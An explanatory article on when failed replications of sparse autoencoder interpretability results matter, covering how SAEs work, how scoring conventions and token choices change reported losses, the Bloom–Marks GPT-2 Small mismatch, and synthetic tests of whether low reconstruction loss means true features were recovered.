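# When a Failed Replication of an Interpretability Result Matters

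## What does it mean to replicate an interpretability result?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify a model's internal parts and work out what each contributes to the model's behaviour. As in any experimental field, a finding becomes more credible when a second team can reproduce it. But second teams often get different numbers, and it is rarely obvious what the difference implies about the original finding.

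Researchers have studied this problem most closely for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each SAE has numerical scores that a second team can try to match, and training one involves many small choices that a paper may leave out.

### Activations, and why researchers take them apart

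A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it turns each token into a list of numbers called the token's activation. Researchers often record activations in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries.

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time is difficult because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Each activation would then be roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set.

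The superposition hypothesis is still unproven for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to mixed concepts for other reasons, and that methods like SAEs can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. This complicates replication because there may be no single correct list of features that two teams should both find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

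An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every learned feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ holds one non-negative strength per learned feature, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, the two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 learned features on Gemma 2 2B.

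Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is a penalty $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as the SAE uses more or stronger features. (Some designs add a third term to revive features that have stopped being active.) For a given training method and dictionary size, making the SAE sparser typically makes its reconstructions less accurate, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jumping Ahead*.

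A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with two entries, $x = (3, 5)$, and a dictionary of four directions of length one: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Let the encoder take the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives 3, 5, 5.8 and −0.6, and then add offsets of −3.5, −4, −1 and 0. The results are −0.5, 1, 4.8 and −0.6. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f = (0, 1, 4.8, 0)$. With no decoder offset, the reconstruction is

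$$\hat{x} = 1\cdot(0, 1) + 4.8\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (2.88,\ 4.84)$$

The errors are 0.12 and 0.16, the reconstruction loss is 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04, and two learned features are active.

The first SAEs also penalised the L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the total loss is 0.04 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.36. Strengths of 1 and 5 on the same two features would reproduce $x$ perfectly, but their total loss is higher, at 0.4 × 6 = 2.40. The L1 penalty therefore favours strengths that are slightly too small, an effect that researchers call shrinkage. A different pair of features also reproduces $x$ perfectly, as $3d_1 + 5d_2$. The two perfect reconstructions have the same error and the same number of active features, so only the L1 penalty distinguishes them, because their strengths sum to 6 and 8.

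SAE designs differ mainly in how they set sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the strengths, so the number of active features depends indirectly on $\lambda$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer.
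- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features directly.

In a ReLU SAE, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the output, so researchers usually also fix the directions at length one. In a BatchTopK SAE, the features active on one token should not depend on which other tokens share its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold after training. They set the threshold by taking the smallest strength kept in each of a set of batches and averaging these values. In their trained SAE, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80.

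These rules can change the scores greatly even with the same dictionary. In the toy case, TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only $d_3$, at strength 4.8, and the reconstruction loss rises from 0.04 to 1.36 with the same four directions.

### What the scores measure

Researchers average the reconstruction loss over many tokens. The average depends on how large the activations are, so they often divide it by the variance of the activations, that is, by the error they would get from always guessing the mean activation:

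$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

If the loss averages 2 and the variance is 10, the fraction of variance unexplained is 0.2 and the fraction explained is 0.8. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of learned features active on one token. With TopK, the researcher chooses L0 in advance. With ReLU or JumpReLU, L0 is a result of training, so the researcher has to try different values of $\lambda$ to reach a target.

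Even a small squared error can hurt the model's predictions if it falls on directions the model relies on. Researchers check for this with patched loss. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how well it predicts the next token. The raw loss is hard to interpret, so many papers compare it with the loss from setting the activation to zero, and report the percentage of that damage the reconstruction avoids. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that this comparison makes SAEs look too good, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly. Their SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million learned features, scored 98.2% on it, but by the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

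A dead feature is a learned feature that never or almost never activates. The cut-off varies. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while Barez and colleagues suggest an activation rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold. In large SAEs, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they used countermeasures. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same nominal size even though one uses many times more features than the other.

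Finally, the training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn substantially different features, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes from earlier work.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and moving to a new setting

Researchers define the terms for replication differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. Machine-learning researchers use other definitions and do not always agree with one another. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues,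 2020) uses four terms. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and finds eight topics grouped under "reproducibility", three of which overlap.

| What the second team uses | Term in Pineau and colleagues | Term in Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, original data | Reproducible | Reproducibility |
| New code, original data | Robust | Replicability |
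| Original code, new data | Replicable | Adaptability |
| New code, new data | Generalisable | Replicability |

Rerunning the original code on the original data is the least demanding test. A mismatch suggests something like a missing setting or a different software version, although a faithful rerun may still differ in the last decimals because hardware and software round numbers differently. A match proves little about the science, because any bug in the original code is also in the rerun. For that reason, Pineau and colleagues see value in rebuilding a method from its written description.

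Such a reimplementation tests both whether the result depends on the quirks of one codebase and how well the authors described what they did, and the two are hard to separate. Pineau and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers, in which 63.5% succeeded. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so this difference may exaggerate the value of a reply. Still, it suggests that many failures came from missing information rather than false findings. Pineau and colleagues leave open whether the field's problem is reproduction or reporting.

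Repeating a study on another model or dataset tests how general the result is, so a different answer need not count against the original. Bussmann and colleagues found such a difference within a single paper. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, on both reconstruction and patched loss. On Gemma 2 2B it still did better on reconstruction, but on patched loss it did better only at the sparsest setting. If two teams had published these results separately, the second might have looked like a failed replication of the first.

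According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), an alternative implementation run on the same data should give "(almost) the same results". Most of the difficulty is in deciding how close the results must be to count as almost the same.

### Four kinds of claim

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any possible outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a claim from earlier research. It argues against defining replication as repeating a procedure to see whether the finding recurs. Whether a study counts as a replication therefore depends on which claim it tests, and an SAE paper usually makes several.

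In a hypothetical case, a team trains an SAE on one layer of an open language model and publishes its reconstruction loss and L0. The team also describes a feature that is active on legal text, shows that switching the feature off makes the model worse at continuing contracts, and recommends its own training recipe over an older one. A second team, working only from the paper, writes its own code, trains an SAE on the same layer, and reports twice the reconstruction loss and twice the L0.

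The most literal claim is that a given recipe, used on a given model, produces a certain loss at a certain L0. The second team's figures are direct evidence for or against this claim, provided that both teams computed loss and L0 in the same way.

The claim about legal text is a different kind of claim, namely that a particular feature exists. Early SAE papers drew attention largely through claims like this, such as those about features for DNA sequences and legal terminology that Korznikov and colleagues mention. To test one, the second team has to search its own dictionary for a matching feature and decide how close the match must be. Its loss figure can't replace this search, because Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the directions that experimenters planted in synthetic data.

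A paper may also claim that a feature has a particular effect on the model. Barez and colleagues split this claim into three checks: whether the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the feature (necessity), whether the feature alone can produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether other behaviours stay the same (specificity). The claim can hold up even when the original feature does not reappear. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. A second team could find a different direction with the same effect, which would support the claim about behaviour but count against any claim that the first direction was unique.

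The recommendation of the recipe is a claim that a method is useful, or better than another. About a fifth of the papers that Raff and colleagues reviewed dealt with how to decide which of two methods is better, making it the largest single topic. To test such a claim, the second team has to train both the new recipe and the older one in its own code and compare them. If both came out at twice their published loss, the ranking would still hold even though neither number had replicated. The difference between the recipes would also have to exceed the difference between seeds, which few published comparisons check rigorously, according to Barez and colleagues. The claim also has to specify what the method is better for, because gains in reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably carry over to practical tasks, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench*.

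So the second team's two figures bear clearly on only one of the four claims. Setting the sparsity penalty too low would have produced more active features and a lower reconstruction loss. The team's SAE has twice as many active features as the original but a higher reconstruction loss, so a low penalty alone doesn't explain the result. It is unclear whether this SAE learned a different set of features, or much the same set with the discrepancy coming from a different way of measuring, other settings or another seed.

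## Is the gap real, or did the two teams measure differently?

Two teams can get very different scores from the same SAE. Joseph Bloom (2024) released 12 SAEs, one for each layer of the model, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, downloaded the weights and scored two of the SAEs with separately written code. Because the weights were the same, a mismatch could come only from the data, the code or the definitions of the scores, and not from the training recipe or seed.

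### How Marks and Bloom traced the mismatch

Each of Bloom's SAEs had about 25,000 learned features, trained on 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Bloom reported a patched loss between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer, against about 3.3 for the unmodified model. Marks tested layers 1 and 7, first on other text and then on OpenWebText, with these results on the second attempt:

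| Score | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched loss | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |
| Explained variance | 98.4% | 95% | 93.1% | 86% |
| L0 | 14.7 | 15 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Features seen active | 83.4% | 46% | 100% | 96% |

A loss of 3.3 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 6.45 to choosing among more than 600. The layer 1 SAE did almost no harm to the model's predictions according to Bloom's figures, but ruined them according to Marks's.

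Marks first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a common length. Padding is easy to predict, so counting it would have made Bloom's patched loss look too low. But Bloom's text contained little padding. Bloom wondered whether the published figures came from too small a batch at the end of training, recalculated them over more batches, and still found a low patched loss. Bloom then estimated an 80% chance of a simple bug and ranked three possible explanations: Marks had taken activations from the wrong place in the model, had used heavily padded text, or had used a different dataset.

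The wrong activations were a plausible explanation because of how Bloom numbered the SAEs. The layer 1 SAE reads the residual stream just before layer 1, so code that reads the stream just after layer 1 would give the SAE activations it was never trained on. But Marks had already checked that two software libraries returned the same activations. The L0 values also nearly agreed, which would be surprising if the SAE were reading the wrong layer. Switching the dataset to OpenWebText improved the reconstruction loss but moved the patched loss at layer 1 from 5.95 to 6.45, further from Bloom's.

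Bloom next loaded one of Marks's own SAEs and got very poor scores. The cause seemed to be the decoder bias, a constant offset that the decoder adds to its output. Some SAEs also subtract this offset from the activation before encoding it, and Bloom thought that Marks's did not. Correcting for this gave reasonable scores, and Bloom hoped that it was the only problem. But the correction helped only some of Marks's other SAEs, and Marks's code turned out to subtract the offset, so Bloom withdrew the explanation. Improving one score is weak evidence that a correction fixes the real error, since two errors can cancel by chance.

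Logan Riggs, a third researcher who had loaded Bloom's SAEs, found that their performance fell markedly once a passage exceeded 128 tokens. Bloom had scored passages of at most 128 tokens, the length used in training, while Marks had scored passages of any length. Marks then cut the passages to 128 tokens and reproduced Bloom's results.

Bloom and Marks had also gotten different reconstruction losses. Most of that gap was a scale factor, because Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations and Marks's code did not.

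### Why only one of the two gaps mattered

The scale factor was harmless because the SAE's weights and reconstructions are the same either way, and anyone who knows the variance can convert one figure into the other.

The gap in patched loss was different because Marks's higher figures were correct for long passages, where the SAEs did fail. Reproducing Bloom's figures at 128 tokens therefore confirmed the original measurement and showed how far it applied. Marks was undecided about which figure researchers should publish, since the SAEs did well on the task they were trained for, but anyone who used them in GPT-2 Small on ordinary text would soon have problems. Marks suggested reporting the patched loss at both lengths.

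*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) explains the failure for the SAE that reads GPT-2 Small's input. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in a passage, and the activation at layer 0 is exactly the sum of the position's vector and the token's vector. The researchers could therefore run every combination of token and position through the SAE. About 50 of its 24,576 features tracked position. The SAE was trained only on passages of up to 128 tokens, so its training data did not include the vectors for later positions.

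Beyond that point, the position features responded as if the token were much earlier in the passage. Features for particular tokens also responded incorrectly. One that should respond to arrows such as "->" also became active on the fragment "leep". The reconstruction error was considerably worse than the error from a random vector of similar length.

This account is exact only for layer 0, since deeper activations aren't a simple sum. But it fits Marks's observation that an SAE Marks had trained on Pythia-70M, a small model from a different family, showed no such collapse on long passages. Pythia encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers and adds no position vector to the residual stream. However, Marks had also trained that SAE on passages of varying length, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

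### How conventions change the loss

Differences of scale are common enough that a second team should rule them out before looking for anything deeper. An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries. Suppose that an SAE's squared error, summed over those entries, is 153.6 on every token. Suppose also that the activations have a summed variance of 1,536, and that their mean is a vector whose squared length is also 1,536. All of the following figures then describe the same reconstructions:

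| Convention | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, summed over entries | 153.6 | 153.6 |
| Squared error, averaged over entries | 153.6 / 768 | 0.2 |
| Length of the error vector | √153.6 | 12.4 |
| Squared error divided by variance | 153.6 / 1,536 | 0.1 |
| The same, without centring | 153.6 / (1,536 + 1,536) | 0.05 |

Summing and averaging differ by a factor of 768 here and 512 in Pythia-70M, whose activations have fewer entries. Marks noticed that both teams had averaged, which made their losses deceptively low. Researchers still have not settled on one convention. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model of patients' disease histories, uses the sum. *VASAE* (2026), which ties SAE directions to words in a model's vocabulary, uses the average.

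The length of the error vector is the square root of the squared error, so if the squared error doubles on every token, the length rises by only 41%. One team could report a loss twice the original and another a loss 1.4 times the original for the same change.

Dividing by the variance matters most when researchers compare layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the typical length of activations and their spread both vary across the layers of GPT-2 Small. Marks's raw loss was 0.069 at layer 1 and 0.81 at layer 7, nearly 12 times as high. As a share of variance, the error less than tripled, from 5% to 14%.

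Centring means subtracting the mean activation before computing the variance. Without it, the denominator also contains the squared length of the mean, so the SAE appears to explain more than it does. In the example above, the mistake halves the reported fraction of unexplained variance. Marks found this mistake in Bloom's code and at first thought it explained why their explained-variance figures differed, but Bloom corrected it and got almost the same values as before. The long passages are a more likely cause, since Marks reproduced Bloom's results after shortening the passages.

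The two teams may also have averaged at different steps. Unexplained variance is usually the average squared error over all tokens divided by their average squared distance from the mean. Some researchers instead compute this ratio for each token and average the ratios. If two tokens have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1, and squared errors of 1 and 0.5, dividing the averages gives 0.75/50.5, or about 0.015. Averaging the ratios gives (0.01 + 0.5)/2, or 0.255, which is about 17 times as large for the same reconstructions.

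Explained variance can also make a large change in loss look small. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the unexplained part rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the loss doubles. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 also doubles the loss. At layer 7, explained variance was 93.1% for Bloom and 86% for Marks, so Marks's loss was about twice Bloom's. Two teams should at least agree that the loss doubled, even though that doesn't settle whether the learned features differ.

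A scale factor that doesn't matter in evaluation can change the SAE if it is present in training. The total loss combines a reconstruction term with a sparsity term weighted by $\lambda$, so the right $\lambda$ depends on how the code computes the reconstruction term. Bloom trained with $\lambda = 0.00008$ and averaged the squared error over 768 entries. If another team copies this value into code that sums the error, reconstruction will count 768 times as much relative to sparsity. All else being equal, the team would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.06 to restore the balance. With the published value, it will train a much less sparse SAE, and the difference will be in the weights themselves.

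### How the choice of tokens changes the scores

Two teams can use the same formula and get different results if they average over different tokens. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in each passage, have very large activations. Because variance depends on squared distances, these tokens can account for most of the variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in GPT-2. With passages of up to 128 tokens, a single direction accounted for 96.7% of the variance, but only 3.9% when they left out the first token of each passage. Their SAE left 0.4% of the variance unexplained on all tokens and 9.4% when they excluded the tokens with extreme activations. A second team that excluded those tokens without saying so would report an unexplained share more than 20 times as large from the same weights.

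Passage length has a similar effect, because shorter passages mean more first tokens in the average. Delisle and Tan scored one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M in several ways:

| Passage length | Tokens counted | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 0.024 |
| 128 | All but the first | 0.040 |
| 512 | All | 0.063 |
| 512 | All but the first | 0.086 |
| 2,049 | All | 0.119 |
| 2,049 | All but the markers between documents | 0.122 |

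The SAE did about equally well throughout, even though the score varies fivefold. When Delisle and Tan excluded the one dominant direction and measured the error in the rest of the activation, the unexplained share stayed between 0.178 and 0.203, and was slightly lower for the longest passages. So longer passages exposed a real failure in Bloom's SAEs, while here they mostly changed the score's denominator. Plotting the raw squared error against position in the passage would distinguish the two cases, because that error rises only when the failure is real.

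Leaving out extreme tokens can raise or lower an SAE's unexplained variance. Qwen Scope is a set of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, and its developers removed extreme activations before training without stating the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried several cut-offs, most of which removed about 0.8% of tokens. For one SAE at layer 7, the unexplained variance fell from 1.02, slightly worse than always guessing the mean, to 0.24, because the SAE had failed on the extreme tokens. For one at layer 30, it rose from 0.07 to 0.28, because the SAE had reconstructed the extreme tokens well enough to lower its overall unexplained variance.

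They also trained two GPT-2 SAEs that differed only in whether extreme activations were filtered out of the training data. On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAE left 9.3% of variance unexplained, compared with 9.4% for the other. On all tokens, the filtered SAE's unexplained variance was about 800 times the other's, and its patched loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11. An unreported filtering step could therefore make a replication appear to fail catastrophically. The rise in patched loss is real, but it comes from a small group of tokens that were left out of the SAE's training data.

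L0 also depends on the text, except where the design fixes it. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, has an L0 in its label. When Delisle and Tan measured L0 on Wikipedia articles, many SAEs were close to their labels, but one labelled 75 had an L0 of 88.8, 18% higher. Marks saw a similar shift on Bloom's layer 1 SAE, where L0 was 17.5 on the first dataset and 15 on OpenWebText. These differences are much smaller than a doubling, so a team that finds twice the L0 probably needs another explanation.

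Counts of dead features depend mostly on how many tokens the researcher examines. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance of never seeing it active in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Marks had checked whether features were active in a batch of 8,192 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 would almost certainly appear in such a batch. The chance of missing a feature is 44% if it is active on one token in 10,000, and 92% if it is active on one in 100,000. Bloom considered rates between roughly one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 typical of a healthy SAE, so a batch of this size was bound to make many working features look dead. Features are even easier to miss in real text because their activity is clustered. A feature for legal terms, for example, is active many times in one contract and then inactive for thousands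 of tokens. Marks suspected this problem from the start and accepted Bloom's higher counts.

### Checks that separate measurement from substance

The simplest precaution is for both teams to score the same tokens. The original team can publish the token sequences it used, the passage length, and any positions it left out. If the SAE is meant for longer passages, both teams should add a second score at that length.

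The second team should then check that it has loaded the SAE correctly by passing a handful of activations through both versions of the code and comparing the outputs entry by entry. Marks used this method to check that the two codebases ran an SAE identically. Comparing averages is less reliable, as the false alarm over the decoder bias showed. The entry-by-entry comparison also catches missing preprocessing. For instance, Delisle and Tan note that the code must centre and rescale each activation before passing it to OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

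Marks proposed a further test for patched loss, which is to run the patching code with the model's true activations in place of the SAE's reconstruction. The result should equal the unmodified model's loss, about 3.3 for GPT-2 Small. If it doesn't, the fault is in the patching code or in how the team computes the loss, because the test doesn't use the SAE's output. Some errors would not show up in this test, such as reading and writing at the same wrong layer or evaluating on passages too long for the SAE.

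The most informative check is to score both sets of weights with both codebases. Suppose the original team reports an unexplained variance of 0.10 for its own SAE, and the second team reports 0.20 for an SAE that it trained itself. Swapping the weights gives two more scores, and their pattern points to the cause:

| Original weights, second team's code | Second team's weights, original code | Likely explanation |
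|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | The codebases measure differently and the SAEs score alike |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | The codebases agree and the SAEs differ |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | Measurement and weights each account for a factor of about 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | The original SAE does worse under the second team's conditions |

The last row shows the pattern to expect if one SAE breaks down on long passages and the other does not. A single conversion factor can't explain it, because changing the code doubles one score and leaves the other unchanged. To find the cause, the teams would have to vary the conditions one at a time, starting with passage length and how they treat the first token.

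If the original weights are not public, the second team can check its code against other SAEs that have published scores. Karvonen and colleagues provide a shared codebase for this and results for more than 200 SAEs. If the second team's code reproduces those results, its measurement is probably sound, although the original team's remains unchecked. Even with shared code, the downstream scores contain some noise. Chanin (2026) measured this noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by rescoring a fixed SAE with new evaluation seeds.

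## Does worse reconstruction mean that different features were learned?

Suppose both teams score both SAEs with the same code on the same tokens, and the second SAE still has twice the reconstruction loss. The gap must then come from the weights. But the second SAE may or may not have learned different features, because several ordinary training differences raise the loss, and some change the dictionary far more than others.

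### What can cause a real gap

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from ten seeds, changing one setting at a time. The table gives the median unexplained variance, excluding the one direction that accounts for nearly all the variance in GPT-2's activations.

| Change to the recipe | L0 | Live features | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (3,072 features, k = 64) | 64 | 2,864 | 0.149 |
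| Half as many features | 64 | 1,530 | 0.176 |
| Twice as many features | 64 | 4,852 | 0.131 |
| k = 32 | 32 | 2,977 | 0.183 |
| k = 128 | 128 | 2,639 | 0.113 |
| One feature starts along the dominant direction | 64 | 2,106 | 0.165 |

Halving the dictionary raised the unexplained variance by 18%. A smaller dictionary also tends to contain coarser features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, explain that when an SAE has fewer learned features than there are true features, training pushes it to mix several true features into one. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, so a small SAE might have a single feature for legal text where a large one has separate features for contracts and court rulings. Despite its lower loss, the larger dictionary isn't better for every purpose. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of learned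 features from about 4,000 to 65,000, patched loss generally improved, but most designs became worse at separating concepts.

Dead features have much the same effect as a smaller dictionary. The SAE in the last row of the table had about a quarter fewer live features than the standard one, and its unexplained variance was between those of the standard and half-size SAEs. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing the starting point affected more than the number of live features.

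Lowering L0 raises the loss because each reconstruction uses fewer features. Halving k raised the unexplained variance by 23%. The wrong L0 can also distort the feature directions.

Stopping training early can leave a dictionary worse than you would expect from its loss. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE through training and found that it explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, compared with 86% at the end. By then, most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting positions. A team that stopped at 5% would report a loss only 1.4 times the final value, even though the dictionary was still mostly random.

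Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern when they reduced the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. One ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens avoided 99.3% of the damage that zeroing the activation does to the model's predictions, compared with 99.5% for the full-data version. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the full-data SAE (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For BatchTopK, 2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

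Two full-data runs with different seeds would not match completely either, so the right comparison for these percentages is the match rate between two such runs, not 100%. Still, the steady rise shows that the features kept changing after the scores had nearly settled. Some changes were large. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the 5-million-token run responded to medical words, while its counterpart from the full-data run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

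There is less evidence about the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that a higher learning rate (larger updates) left fewer live features in every type of SAE tested but, up to a point, barely affected the trade-off between L0 and patched loss. An optimiser setting can therefore change the dictionary without changing these scores much. Training can also fail outright. One of Delisle and Tan's runs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B ended with an unexplained variance of about 2.4 outside the dominant direction, much worse than always guessing the mean.

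None of the changes in the table came close to doubling the loss. The hypothetical second team from the start of this report had twice the original loss despite also having twice the original L0. On GPT-2, doubling k cut the unexplained variance by 24%. If the same held for the second team, its loss should have been 0.76 times the original, so its actual loss is about 2.6 times the loss expected from its L0. A somewhat smaller dictionary could not account for that. The team should check whether the run failed or was very short, or whether several differences acted together.

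### A test with known true features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data with known features. They used 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each synthetic activation was a sum of the active features, 20 on average, each multiplied by a random positive strength.

They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of features, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. Every SAE had 3,200 learned features and a target L0 of 20, both of which matched the data exactly. For each true feature, they found the most similar learned direction.

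In the first setting, every true feature was active equally often, on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features.

The second setting was closer to real language data, where a few features are common and most are rare. Feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%. This result matters more for replication because it shows that dictionaries can be very different even when their reconstruction scores are about the same.

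An SAE can reconstruct this well with the wrong directions partly because it has so many to choose from. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to an activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Using that direction alone removes about 12% of the squared error, and an SAE can use 20. Many different dictionaries can therefore give a fair reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it enforces the limit on every sample, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

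*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* gives a more extreme example.

Across the 200 synthetic runs in this 2026 paper, the SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but only 0.42% of true features had a match at a similarity of 0.95. The SAEs had roughly ten times as many active features as the data, which makes a low loss much easier to reach.

### Why training favours frequent features

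Crowding doesn't explain why the SAEs in the second setting found the common features and missed the rare ones. The explanation lies in how the loss averages over samples. Suppose that true feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of samples, with strength $c_i$. If the SAE leaves it out entirely, and no other feature compensates, the average squared error rises by about

$$\Delta_i \approx p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

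The typical strength was the same for every feature, so the reconstruction error from missing one depended almost entirely on how often it was active. Missing a feature that is active on one sample in 16 adds 1,000 times as much error as missing one that is active on one in 16,000.

The formula implies that the most frequent 7% of features in this experiment account for about half of the total variance, while the rarer half, some 1,600 features, account for about 0.7%. An SAE could miss all of those rarer features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. If a published finding concerns a rare feature, such as one for a particular legal phrase, the overall loss is almost no evidence of whether a second SAE has it.

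### How far the synthetic result carries over

The exact percentages probably do not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's large advantage did not carry over to real activations from Gemma 2 2B, and they call that advantage an artifact of their simplified setup. The true features in that setup were also independent of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together.

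The synthetic space may also be unusually crowded. In its 100 dimensions, each true feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. The figure is about 0.15 in the space Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, which has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to be as crowded as theirs.

Their benchmark also includes correlated features and hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only when "animal" is. Better reconstruction still didn't mean better recovery of the true features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit the remaining error, reconstructed best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers made the space more crowded, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more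 variance but matched the true features less well.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAE types on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Matryoshka came last on recovery, and at an L0 of 20 the four types ranked in the same order on explained variance and recovery. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, either of which could explain the disagreement. So lower loss sometimes goes with better recovery, but a team can't assume that it will.

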